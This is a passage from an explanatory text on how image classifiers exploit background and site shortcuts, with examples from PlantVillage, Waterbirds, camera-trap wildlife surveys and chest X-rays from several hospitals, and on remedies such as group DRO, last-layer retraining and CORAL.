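Training on pictures with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points. The model's scores then differed by at most 3.8 points across five tests that kept the object and varied the background. As with the deer and boar, there was a tradeoff, because the model did worse on unaltered photographs than one trained in the ordinary way.

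Recent classifiers still carry this information. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) examined five classifiers that effectively form an answer at each position of a coarse grid and then average the answers. With the object blanked out, at least one background position still gave the object's exact class, out of 1,000, in 25–38% of images. An image counted even if only one position was right, so the classifier's averaged answer could still have been wrong.

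### How unusual the background is

The swaps by Xiao and colleagues compare matching backgrounds with mismatched ones. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, put the mismatch on a scale. A trained classifier holds a list of weights for each class, and two classes that look alike to it have similar lists. The researchers therefore defined the distance between classes i and j as

d(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| |uⱼ|)

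where uᵢ and uⱼ are the two lists of weights. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way. The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them.

They then erased the original object from each of 260 photographs and pasted in objects from 918 classes. For each background, they ranked the new objects by their distance from the erased one. They tested 35 models on the resulting 953,862 pictures.

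Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. Averaged over the models, it was 14.5 points lower for the most distant 25 ranks than for the nearest 25. Objects in distant ranks might be harder to recognise anywhere, so the researchers adjusted for differences between individual cutouts and backgrounds, and for size and placement. This reduced the fall to 9.9 points. The decline appeared in all 35 models, including one trained on pictures with captions.

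The result depends on the definition of distance. The curves looked different when the researchers measured distance using a database of word meanings or a language model's representations of the class names. So the finding concerns what image classifiers treat as similar, which may not match what people would call an unusual setting. Using classifiers to build the scale that tests them also risks circularity. The researchers found the same decline when they rebuilt the scale from networks originally trained without labels, although they still used ImageNet labels to fit the last step.

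The average also combines backgrounds that had opposite effects. With most backgrounds, accuracy fell as the object became less related to the scene, and nature scenes showed this most. With a smaller number, more often streets, rooms and other human settings, accuracy rose as the object became less related.

One vision transformer, a model that divides a picture into patches and combines them into a final answer, often seemed to recognise the object but give a different answer. In one group of errors, many patches pointed to the right class, and that class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of cases. The researchers wrote a rule that switched to the model's second choice when the patches supporting it formed a compact cluster and the top two scores were close. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, but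 the researchers measured this on the same pictures they had used to choose the rule's settings.

### Eight pixels of a plain backdrop

A plain backdrop may not solve the problem, even though it contains no beach or pasture. The PlantVillage collection is an example. It has 54,305 photographs of single leaves from 14 crops, in 38 classes such as "tomato, late blight" and "grape, healthy". The photographers took each leaf off the plant and laid it on a grey or black background. Many researchers have reported accuracy above 98% on this collection.

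Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced every photograph to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. These pixels contain almost no leaf and no information about disease. A standard classifier with default settings, given only those pixels, still named the right class for 49.0% of test pictures. Guessing evenly among the 38 classes would give 2.6%, and always naming the largest class would do somewhat better, but still far below 49%. As a control, Noyan did the same with handwritten digits on a uniform background, and accuracy was 11.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

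The likely explanation is that pictures of one class tend to come from the same session, with the same light and backdrop. The test used a random split, so pictures from one session could end up in both the training and test sets.

Light and camera settings affect the leaf as well as the backdrop, so removing the backdrop may not remove the cue. Noyan tested this by predicting the class from a single number, the picture's blur. The predictions were correct 11.7% of the time when blur was measured on the whole picture and 10.0% when it was measured on the leaf only. This is weaker evidence than the eight-pixel result, because unequal class sizes could explain part of such low scores.

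A model may make little use of a cue that is available, so the eight pixels don't prove that ordinary plant-disease models rely on the background. Molhi (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, tested a network on a 15-class version of PlantVillage. The network scored 98.97% on whole images, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone, so it evidently took most of its information from the leaf area. Testing it on pictures from elsewhere is the only way to tell whether it used the disease or the lighting on the leaf. Noyan cites an earlier network that was right 99% of the time on PlantVillage but 31% of the time on pictures from other online sources.

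Adding pictures from other sources can create a new shortcut. Noyan gives the example of a later collection that added field photographs to PlantVillage, extending it to 58 classes. Of these, 18 had only field pictures and 28 had only laboratory pictures. A model could rule out many classes by recognising whether a picture came from a field or a laboratory. New sites help only if each supplies several of the classes the model has to separate.

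Models can also use background cues in agricultural datasets other than PlantVillage. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of eight agricultural datasets. In six of them, models classified patches that were mostly background more accurately than chance. Unequal class sizes explained only part of this.

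### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Researchers who want to compare remedies need a dataset where they control the cue. The land birds and water birds of the earlier sections come from one, called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another. In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background:

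| Bird | Background | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | Land | 3,498 |
| Land bird | Water | 184 |
| Water bird | Water | 1,057 |
| Water bird | Land | 56 |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes.

The background is misleading in only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, so a classifier that got every such picture wrong could still score 95% on data with the same mix. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a standard network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group, even though it classified all the training pictures correctly, including the 56 water birds on land. It had fitted those exceptions without learning a rule that worked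 on new ones.

### Group DRO

Standard training minimises the average error over all the pictures. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's internal numbers and L_g is its average error on group g. In practice, the procedure keeps a weight q_g for each group. After each step, it multiplies the weight of the group it just sampled by exp(η × L_g), then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The constant η sets how fast the weights change. Groups with large errors gain weight, so the network learns more from their pictures.

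Group DRO does not work well if the network can memorise the training set. Once the network classifies every training picture correctly, the error is close to zero in all four groups, and changing the groups' weights has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to limit memorisation, either with a strong penalty on large parameter values or by stopping training early. With the penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group, while standard training fell to 21.3%, because a standard network that cannot memorise the exceptions does best on average by fitting the other pictures instead.

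The researchers then searched for the best settings for each method, and also tried a simpler remedy that samples all four groups equally often. The figures are percentages of correct answers on Waterbirds:

| Training method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0 | 63.7 |
| Equal sampling of the groups | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 |

Equal sampling gave most of the improvement here, but it was less dependable elsewhere. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" are the shortcut, equal sampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO.

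### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier weights the features that the earlier layers extract. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) started instead from the idea that if the earlier layers already extract features of the bird as well as the background, changing how the last layer weights them should be enough.

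To check this, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested each one twice, once on ordinary test pictures and once with the same kinds of birds on plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracy, in percent:

| Training pictures | Ordinary test | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Half of backgrounds match | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% match | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| All match | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

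The networks recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost equally well, regardless of the backgrounds they were trained on. Even the network that had seen no exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background had learned useful features of the bird, and it failed only when a background competed with them. Bersch and colleagues found something similar in their transformer, where the object could be identified from the patches but the final answer did not use that information.

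In the bottom row, a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds did little better on ordinary pictures than one trained with the shortcut, because it had never had to ignore a background. Cropping or masking therefore has to happen when the model is in use as well as during training, which requires a reliable way of finding the object in new pictures.

Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy was to freeze the earlier layers and retrain the last one on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each group. This matched or beat the best earlier methods on standard tests and needed only a small fraction of the computation. The small set had to be pictures the network had not trained on, because reusing training pictures worked considerably less well. Tsoy and Konstantinov later found that this retraining leaves some of the extra error in place.

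These networks had an advantage because they had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. The standard classifier in the comparison by Li and colleagues lacked that advantage and did far worse on its worst group. To see whether prior training was essential, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures that joined a digit to a vehicle, much like those of Shah and colleagues. Retraining the last layer could recover most of the information about the vehicle when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, but much of that information was missing when the digit matched in all of them. A few training pictures that break the shortcut therefore seem to matter most when the intended cue is much harder to learn than the shortcut.

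### What both remedies require

Group DRO needs a background label for every training picture to assign it to a group. Retraining the last layer needs such labels only for a small set. Both methods require someone to suspect that the model relies on the background and then find enough pictures without the usual background. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that even methods designed to train without group labels generally use a validation set with many such pictures to choose their settings.

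Waterbirds is also an easier problem than generalising to a new place, because the test pictures belong to the same four groups as the training pictures, in different proportions. Group DRO protects against changes in those proportions, but it gives no such guarantee for a new background, such as a car park, or for a cue that nobody labelled.

### Household objects in richer and poorer homes

Changing backgrounds does not help when the objects themselves look different. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested commercial image-recognition services on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects that records each family's income. Their version covered 264 homes in 54 countries. The services were about 10 percentage points less accurate for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500. They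 were 15–20 points more accurate for homes in the United States than for homes in Somalia or Burkina Faso.

The researchers found two main causes of the errors. Some objects looked different, such as a bar of soap in Nepal that the services labelled as food, where soap in a richer home might come in a pump bottle. Others were in unfamiliar surroundings, such as toothbrushes outside a bathroom. Only the toothbrush errors suggest a shortcut. The soap errors may occur because the training data included few bars of soap, in which case the remedy is more pictures of soap rather than a way to ignore the background. The overall gap does not show how much each cause contributes.

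Both problems are likely when most training photographs come from Europe and North America, as they do in the common collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) built another test, GeoDE, by asking people in six world regions to photograph objects instead of collecting pictures from the web. It has 61,940 photographs in 40 classes, so researchers can compare the same kinds of object across regions.

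*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly 100 models on Dollar Street and GeoDE. Accuracy differed by 7–20 points between regions even for CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with captions and are a component of many vision-language models. Models with better ImageNet scores often had larger gaps, because they had improved more in the regions where accuracy was already high. The tested models are now more than three years old, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026.

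In early experiments, the same researchers retrained only the last layer on a more representative set of photographs, which reduced the gap between regions by more than two thirds on both collections. The earlier layers had apparently learned much of what the models needed to recognize objects from poorer homes, even though the original training pictures seldom showed such objects.

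## Camera traps: familiar animals at unfamiliar sites

Biologists survey wildlife with camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when something warm or moving passes. A single survey can produce millions of pictures, so biologists want software to identify the animals. They usually train it on pictures from existing cameras and then use it on pictures from new cameras.

Camera traps are well suited to studying location shortcuts. A fixed camera photographs the same trees and rocks for months, so a classifier's training data contains many images of each background. No photographer chooses the light or centres the animal. Cameras in the same region record the same species, so researchers can test a classifier on familiar animals at new sites without editing the pictures.

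Each camera also has its own set of species that appear regularly, so the background correlates with the label. The earlier example of deer and boar was invented, but real camera data contain the same kind of correlation.

A new site changes more than the background, however. Camera angle and image colour also vary, and at night some cameras use infrared light while others use a white flash. Any of these differences could cause poor results at a new camera.

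### Ten familiar cameras and nine new ones

Beery and colleagues, whose cow pictures appeared in the previous section, studied 20 randomly chosen camera sites in the American Southwest. The cameras took 57,868 pictures, which biologists sorted into 15 animal classes and empty frames. The researchers trained on ten sites, used one to decide when to stop training, and tested on the other nine.

At the ten training sites, pictures from even-numbered days were used for training and pictures from odd-numbered days for testing. This kept almost all bursts of near-identical frames within either the training set or the test set, but every background appeared in both. The days were alternated because splitting the data at a single date made the test harder, as vegetation and animals changed with the seasons. The score at familiar sites therefore also reflects familiar seasons.

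The researchers trained a standard image network on whole pictures and then on crops, using boxes that people had drawn around the animals. They also tried using the whole burst of frames from each trigger by taking the network's most confident answer. The figures are percentages of wrong answers, leaving out empty frames:

| Input | Familiar sites | New sites | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
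| Whole picture | 19.06 | 41.04 | 115% |
| Cropped animal | 8.14 | 19.56 | 140% |
| Whole picture, best of burst | 17.70 | 34.53 | 95% |
| Cropped animal, best of burst | 7.06 | 15.77 | 123% |

Including empty frames made little difference, although the researchers had wondered whether a network that must also recognise them would be more likely to memorise backgrounds. With empty frames, the whole-picture errors were 20.83% and 41.08%. The overall mix of species was similar at the two groups of sites, so it probably does not explain the gap.

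More training pictures reduced errors at new sites, but slowly. By another measure of error, the network needed about 500 training examples of a class to reach a given level at familiar sites and about 10,000 to reach the same level at new ones. These numbers come from lines that fit the data loosely, so the twentyfold difference is a rough estimate.

The new sites were slightly harder, but most of the increase in errors seems to come from training at the other sites. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) tested three pretrained models on crops from the same sites without training them on images from any of these cameras. One of them, CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, was right on 39.1% of crops from the ten original training sites and 34.7% of crops from the nine test sites. Error rates rose by 7–8% for all three models, compared with 140% for the network that Beery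 and colleagues trained.

Accuracy drops similarly in other collections. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites an earlier study of 55 classes in Canadian parks, where the best model was 95.6% accurate at the training locations and 68.7% accurate at new ones.

### How much of the failure is background

Cropping cut the error at new sites by more than half, from 41.04% to 19.56%. It cut the error at familiar sites by a larger proportion, although a background shortcut should have been helping there. The drop at new sites therefore doesn't show that the background caused half the errors.

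Cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input. The network shrinks every input to 299 by 299 pixels, so a distant fox in a whole picture may become a small blur. A crop preserves more of its detail, which helps at every site. With cropping, errors increased by 140% from familiar to new sites, compared with 115% for whole pictures. The increase would have stayed at 115% if cropping had only preserved detail and had corrected the same share of errors everywhere, and it should have been smaller if cropping had also removed a shortcut.

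In percentage points, though, the gap fell from 22.0 to 11.4. The odds of an error were 3.0 times as high at new sites as at familiar ones with whole pictures, and 2.7 times as high with crops. Whether cropping helped more at new sites depends on the measure, so this experiment alone can't show how much of the failure came from the background.

Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, used newer networks on the same collection and added a step. After cropping the animals, they used Segment Anything, a program that outlines objects, to remove the background left inside each crop. The table averages the accuracy of three networks, in percent:

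| Input | Familiar sites | New site | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 84.6 | 55.9 | 28.7 |
| Cropped animal | 89.0 | 75.7 | 13.3 |
| Cropped animal, background removed | 87.3 | 73.5 | 13.8 |

Cropping removed 28% of the errors at the familiar sites and 45% at the new site. Networks that relied on the background would show this pattern, so the background probably mattered. Removing the rest of the background gave no further improvement on average. Something other than background pixels seems to account for much of the remaining 13 points.

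The results for the new site call for caution because they come from a single camera, which Beery and colleagues had set aside for validation. The outlining program also did badly on infrared pictures and small animals, so it may have removed useful parts of some animals along with the background.

A model can still identify the camera from the light on an animal after the background is removed, as with the leaves in PlantVillage. Some errors may not involve a shortcut. In one sequence from a new site, the network that Beery and colleagues trained on crops labelled a bobcat a domestic cat in all three frames. In another, it labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose a raccoon.

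Accuracy at familiar sites was a poor guide to accuracy at a new one. Vyskočil and Picek compared nine networks on whole pictures. The network with the highest accuracy at familiar sites (86.8%) had the lowest at the new site (35.8%). The best network at the new site (60.4%) ranked second from last at the familiar sites.

### Finding the animal before naming it

At new sites, models are better at finding an animal in a picture than at identifying its species. Beery and colleagues trained two detectors to draw boxes around animals and scored them by average precision, which rewards finding the animals without drawing false boxes. The detectors scored about 77% at familiar sites and 70–71% at new ones. When the researchers used the most confident box from each burst, the scores at familiar and new sites were within one point of each other, at about 85%. This may be because a familiar hillside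 can help a model predict the species but is little help in predicting where in the frame the animal is standing.

Many current systems therefore separate finding animals from naming them. MegaDetector, an open detector trained on a large collection of camera-trap pictures, draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles but does not identify species. A second model then names the animal in each box. Google's SpeciesNet is one such model, with more than 2,000 labels and training on more than 65 million pictures. It also uses the camera's country to rule out species that do not live there. Country is a safer cue than a familiar tree stump in the background, because species ranges apply to every camera in the country. When SpeciesNet is unsure, it gives a broader label such as "deer family".

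In *To crop or not to crop* (2024), Ahumada, Beery and colleagues tested whether the extra detection step is worthwhile. Cropping improved macro F1 by about 25% on a very large collection, with similar improvements on two other datasets. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its pictures that the model labels correctly with the share of the model's labels for that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages this score over all species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The improvement doesn't show how much the background had been misleading the model, since cropping also makes small animals easier to see.

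Cropping fails when the detector misses the animal. Vyskočil and Picek compared two ways of handling pictures in which MegaDetector found nothing. Labelling them all empty gave an overall accuracy of 49–50%. Passing them to a second classifier that used the whole picture raised this to 67–68%. However, the whole picture includes the background, so some risk of a location shortcut returns for the pictures in which the animal is hardest to find.

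The detector can also work better in places it was trained on. In the same study, cropping improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the American and New Zealand collections but by only 5.2 points on a private European one. The researchers suggest that MegaDetector's training data probably did not include the European pictures.

### Training for rules that hold at every camera

Cropping requires someone to suspect the background and remove it. Another approach is to label each picture with the camera that took it and use a training method that favors features that work across all the cameras. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested this approach on ten datasets. One of them, iWildCam, has 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras around the world, in 182 classes including "empty". The researchers trained on pictures from 243 cameras, used 32 others to choose settings and tested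 on the remaining 48.

Ordinary training only tries to reduce the average error. Two of the tested methods add a penalty, which they calculate from the features (the numbers that the classifier's last layer weights):

total = average error + λ × penalty

The constant λ sets how much the penalty matters.

CORAL (short for correlation alignment) adds a penalty when a network's features differ between cameras. At each training step, it takes pictures from a few cameras and calculates, for each camera, the average of every feature and how the features vary together. The penalty grows as these statistics differ more between cameras. A feature that responds to one camera's green hillside raises the penalty, so training pushes the network to drop it.

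Adversarial domain training has the same aim but uses a second network, which is trained to identify the camera from the first network's features. The first network is trained both to classify the animal correctly and to make the second network fail. If the second network does no better than chance, the features no longer contain any information about the camera that it can use.

Both methods could push the classifier to discard information about the animal itself when cameras record animals in different proportions. Suppose 90% of one camera's pictures show deer and 10% show boar, while another camera has the opposite mix. A perfect deer feature, equal to 1 for deer and 0 for boar, averages 0.9 at the first camera and 0.1 at the second. CORAL would penalise this difference. In adversarial training, the second network could use the feature to identify the camera 90% of the time in an equal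 mix of pictures from the two cameras.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead trains the network to produce features for which the same last layer is optimal at every camera. In the earlier deer and boar example, the best weights at the original sites were 2.94 for the background and 1.73 for the shape. At a site where the background is uninformative, they are 0 and 1.73. No single last layer is best at both, so IRM penalises the network for using the background. If the network drops the background, a weight of 1.73 for the shape is best at every site and the penalty disappears.

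However, IRM lowers accuracy at the original sites from 95% to 85%. It also needs training sites where the relationship between animal and background differs. If deer stood on open hillside at every training site, 2.94 would be the best weight at all of them and IRM would keep the shortcut. Different mixes of animals across sites cause problems here too, because the best last layer for a camera that mostly photographs deer is biased towards predicting "deer".

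Koh and colleagues compared CORAL and IRM with ordinary training, with group DRO (which concentrates on whichever camera has the largest error) and with giving each species equal weight. The figures are macro F1 scores, out of 100:

| Training method | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| Equal weight for each species | 42.2 | 26.2 |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 |
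| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 |

Only CORAL did better than ordinary training at new cameras, by 1.8 points. That is small compared with the 16-point gap between familiar and new cameras, and not much larger than the standard deviation of 1.3 across three runs of ordinary training. IRM did badly at the familiar cameras too, so it didn't simply trade accuracy there for more stable rules. The researchers suspect that their estimate of IRM's penalty is inaccurate for cameras with few pictures, and half the cameras had about 194 or fewer.

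With ordinary training, accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6% at new cameras, a much smaller proportional drop than in macro F1. About a third of the pictures are empty, and a few common species make up many of the rest. A model's accuracy can therefore be almost as high at a new camera even when it does much worse on the rare animals that conservationists most need to find.

This comparison did not include adversarial training, but Beery and colleagues had tried a version of it on their 20 sites and found no improvement. Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *SATOYAMACT*, using 12,642 cropped animal images from three farming and woodland areas of Japan, about 76% of them infrared pictures taken at night. In the hardest area, Wakayama, a gap of 16–27 percentage points persisted with four pretrained networks and with CORAL, adversarial training and group DRO.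 Part of the gap may come from the recording format, since one area supplied photographs and the other two video.

A model can still be useful at an unfamiliar site if it passes difficult pictures to a person. In Wakayama, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 81.5% when the model classified only the half of the pictures with the highest confidence scores.

### A model that knows more species

Pretraining on a much larger and more varied image collection might make site-specific training unnecessary. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested this with BioCLIP 2, a model that can match pictures to the names of more than 800,000 species. For each of 546 cameras from 17 collections, they gave the model a list of the species expected there and had it name the animals in cropped images, without further training.

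BioCLIP 2's accuracy, with every species weighted equally, was above 90% at 161 cameras but only 50–80% at another 162. The model's confidence only moderately predicted where it would be accurate, so a biologist can't rely on confidence to decide whether the model needs extra training for a new camera.

Training the model further on pictures from the camera where it will be used can make it less accurate. The researchers divided each camera's record into periods of about 30 days or longer. After each period, they retrained the model on all the labelled pictures so far and tested it on the next period. Retraining lowered accuracy at each of 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of starting accuracies. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%, and at one camera it fell from 66.0% to 11.4%.

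One reason was that most cameras photograph a few species far more often than the rest. On average, the two most common species made up about 71% of a camera's pictures, or roughly 4,500, while the two rarest together made up about 49 pictures. A model retrained on these pictures can learn that the answer is usually "deer" without recognising any background. Favouring common species hurt scores because the test gave all species equal weight.

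The other reason was change over time. Plants grow, the light changes and animals migrate, so next month's pictures may differ from all the earlier ones. To separate the two causes, the researchers also trained a model for each camera on pictures from every period, including the test periods, but left out the test pictures themselves. These models should have faced little change between training and testing. They still did worse than the original BioCLIP 2 at 214 of the 546 cameras, so change over time was not the only problem.

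Two adjustments made retraining useful. The first, balanced softmax, includes the number of training pictures of each species, n, in the formula for the model's probabilities:

P(species c) = n_c × exp(score_c) / sum over all species k of n_k × exp(score_k)

During training, the counts account for deer being common, so the model's score for "deer" doesn't have to. When the model is in use, its predictions use only the scores, without the counts. The second adjustment, LoRA, keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additions to them, which helps preserve what the model learned earlier.

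When the researchers trained on pictures from every period, either adjustment alone improved accuracy by less than 1%, but the two together helped much more. With both adjustments, retraining on past pictures raised average accuracy at the 20 cameras to 82.2%. Accuracy was higher than the original BioCLIP 2's at 15 of them, and the largest gains were mostly where that model had been weakest. Training on pictures from every period raised the average to 90.4%. Some of this further gain reflects change over time, but the model also had more pictures to learn from.

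Stopping training too early could make the model worse, even with the adjustments. At eight cameras with more than a year of records, a model trained on the first quarter of the periods averaged 73.1% on later periods, compared with 76.2% for the untrained model. Training on three quarters gave 82.7%, but each version was tested only on the periods after its training, so the tests differed.

### From Africa to America

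Moving a model to another continent changes the animals it sees as well as the places. Santamaria and colleagues trained an adapter, a small add-on to CLIP, on pictures from the Serengeti in Tanzania. The adapted model correctly classified 84.77% of new pictures from the same collection, but only 16.17% of pictures from the nine American test sites that Beery and colleagues used.

This fall of almost 69 points does not measure how much the model relied on African backgrounds, because the animals changed too. The Serengeti pictures have 46 classes and the American ones 16, with different animals, so the model had to name many species absent from its training pictures. CLIP without the adapter was right on only 34.67% of the same American pictures, so training on African pictures reduced accuracy by 18.5 points. The training may have taught the model cues that worked only in the Serengeti,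 or made it forget what it had known about other animals. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

The researchers' own system, WildIng, adds written descriptions. One language model describes what each species looks like, and a second describes the animal in the picture. The system compares both the picture and its description with the species descriptions, then averages the two similarities. The idea is that a phrase such as "spotted coat" should mean the same in a desert as on a savanna.

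WildIng correctly classified 39.96% of pictures from the nine American test sites. That is far better than the adapter, but only 2.4 points better than Long-CLIP, the model WildIng was built on, which had no Serengeti training. The gain over Long-CLIP was larger at the other ten American sites, which were equally new to both models. WildIng scored 50.06% there, compared with 42.41% for Long-CLIP.

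Training on nearby sites worked much better. WildCLIP, another model based on CLIP, was right on 37.52% of pictures from the nine test sites after training in the Serengeti and 84.47% after training on the ten American sites. The test cameras were new to it both times, but the American training pictures showed the same species as the test pictures, in similar landscapes.

### When a local model only has finer labels

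A model for one region can appear to recognise animals better just because its labels are more suitable. Fergus built DeepFaune-UK by adapting DeepFaune, a classifier from a French-led group, to 28 British classes and combining it with MegaDetector. DeepFaune-UK gave the exact species or correctly reported an empty frame for 88.8% of 20,212 pictures from a British volunteer project, compared with 56.5% for the latest DeepFaune and 59.0% for SpeciesNet.

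DeepFaune has a label for "squirrel" but not for red or grey squirrels, so it could not get any squirrel picture right in that comparison. When Fergus accepted any label that was correct at DeepFaune's level of detail, the order changed:

| Model | Exact species | Same level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK, first version tested | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| DeepFaune-UK, newer starting model | 90.6% | 90.6% |
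| DeepFaune | 56.5% | 91.4% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% |

The finer labels are useful in Britain, which protects its native red squirrels and tries to control the invasive grey ones. Someone deciding where to set a trap needs to know which species is present. But DeepFaune-UK's large lead in identifying exact species came from its labels, and does not show that training in Britain made it better at recognising the animals.

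The extra labels also allowed new kinds of error. The first version misclassified 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species that did not appear in the test set. It also reported animals in 29.7% of empty frames, compared with 11.3% for DeepFaune and 7.4% for SpeciesNet. Many of these errors began with the detector, which passed patches of background to a classifier that could not label them "empty".

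Fergus also found that 1,039 of the original test pictures were exact copies of pictures in the project's own archive, mostly in the training set. The results above exclude every burst that contained a copy. As a stricter test, he used 1,850 pictures from contributors with no copied pictures. Both versions of DeepFaune-UK and DeepFaune itself scored between 89.9% and 90.6% at the same level of detail, with no significant differences. The overlap in sites therefore does not seem to have inflated DeepFaune-UK's results, though a sample this small might not reveal a difference of one or two percentage points.

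Training on more of the British pictures made almost no difference. The first version was 88.7% accurate on the main test set, at the coarser level of detail, when trained on a random tenth of the pictures (about 150 per class on average), and 87.9% accurate when trained on all 42,719. That difference is within the variation between runs. The result suggests that labelling ten times as many pictures from the same archive would have improved accuracy little. It is weak evidence about how many cameras a project needs, because the random tenth came from across the whole archive.

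## Chest X-rays and tissue slides: recognising the hospital

Medical images contain traces of the hospital that produced them, just as pictures from a fixed camera all show the same trees. X-ray departments use different machines and different metal letters to mark the patient's left or right side, and pathology laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in their own ways. Because hospitals also treat different patients, a trace that identifies the hospital can indicate how likely a disease is. Cropping helped with camera traps partly because the trees and the animal occupy different parts of the picture, but it can't remove the effect of a stain or scanner setting, which changes how the tissue itself looks.

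### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia:

| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
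| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too ill to go to the X-ray department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling also differed between the two, and this explains some of the difference in rates, because Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia whenever a radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility.

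The researchers trained the same kind of network on NIH pictures, on Mount Sinai pictures and on both. They kept each patient's pictures on one side of the split between training and testing, except in Indiana, which they used only for testing. The figures are AUCs:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
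| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse at the other's hospital than at their own. Their smaller drops in Indiana could be due to chance, since Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The model trained on data from both had by far the best score at the hospitals it was trained on and the largest drop in Indiana, from 0.931 to 0.815.

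### How pooling two hospitals creates a shortcut

Recognising the hospital greatly helps a model rank patients in the pooled data, because a Mount Sinai patient was nearly 30 times as likely as an NIH patient to have the pneumonia label. It can't help rank patients from the same hospital. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Its AUC was 0.861, higher than any network achieved within a single hospital.

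If a tie counts as half right, the AUC of a ranking by hospital alone works out as

AUC = (a + b) / 2

where a is the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai and b is the share of other patients who come from NIH. The hospitals' overall rates imply that a was about 0.92 and b about 0.80 in the pooled test set, which gives 0.86.

Similar arithmetic nearly reproduces the score of the model trained on both hospitals. Suppose it ranked patients within each hospital as well as the table above shows, and always put Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients:

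| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | 100% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.7% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0% |

The weighted total is 92.9%, almost the same as the reported AUC of 0.931. This doesn't prove that the model used the hospital in every mixed pair. The model trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that the two hospitals' rates differ, but it still scored 0.862 on the pooled test, perhaps because Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker.

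Either way, the score of 0.931 is of little use to a doctor, who has to compare patients within one hospital. Within a single hospital, the joint model did about as well as the models trained on that hospital alone. The inflated score could also mislead someone choosing a screening tool. With a threshold that caught about 95% of pneumonia cases, the joint model correctly cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled test, but 23% in Indiana.

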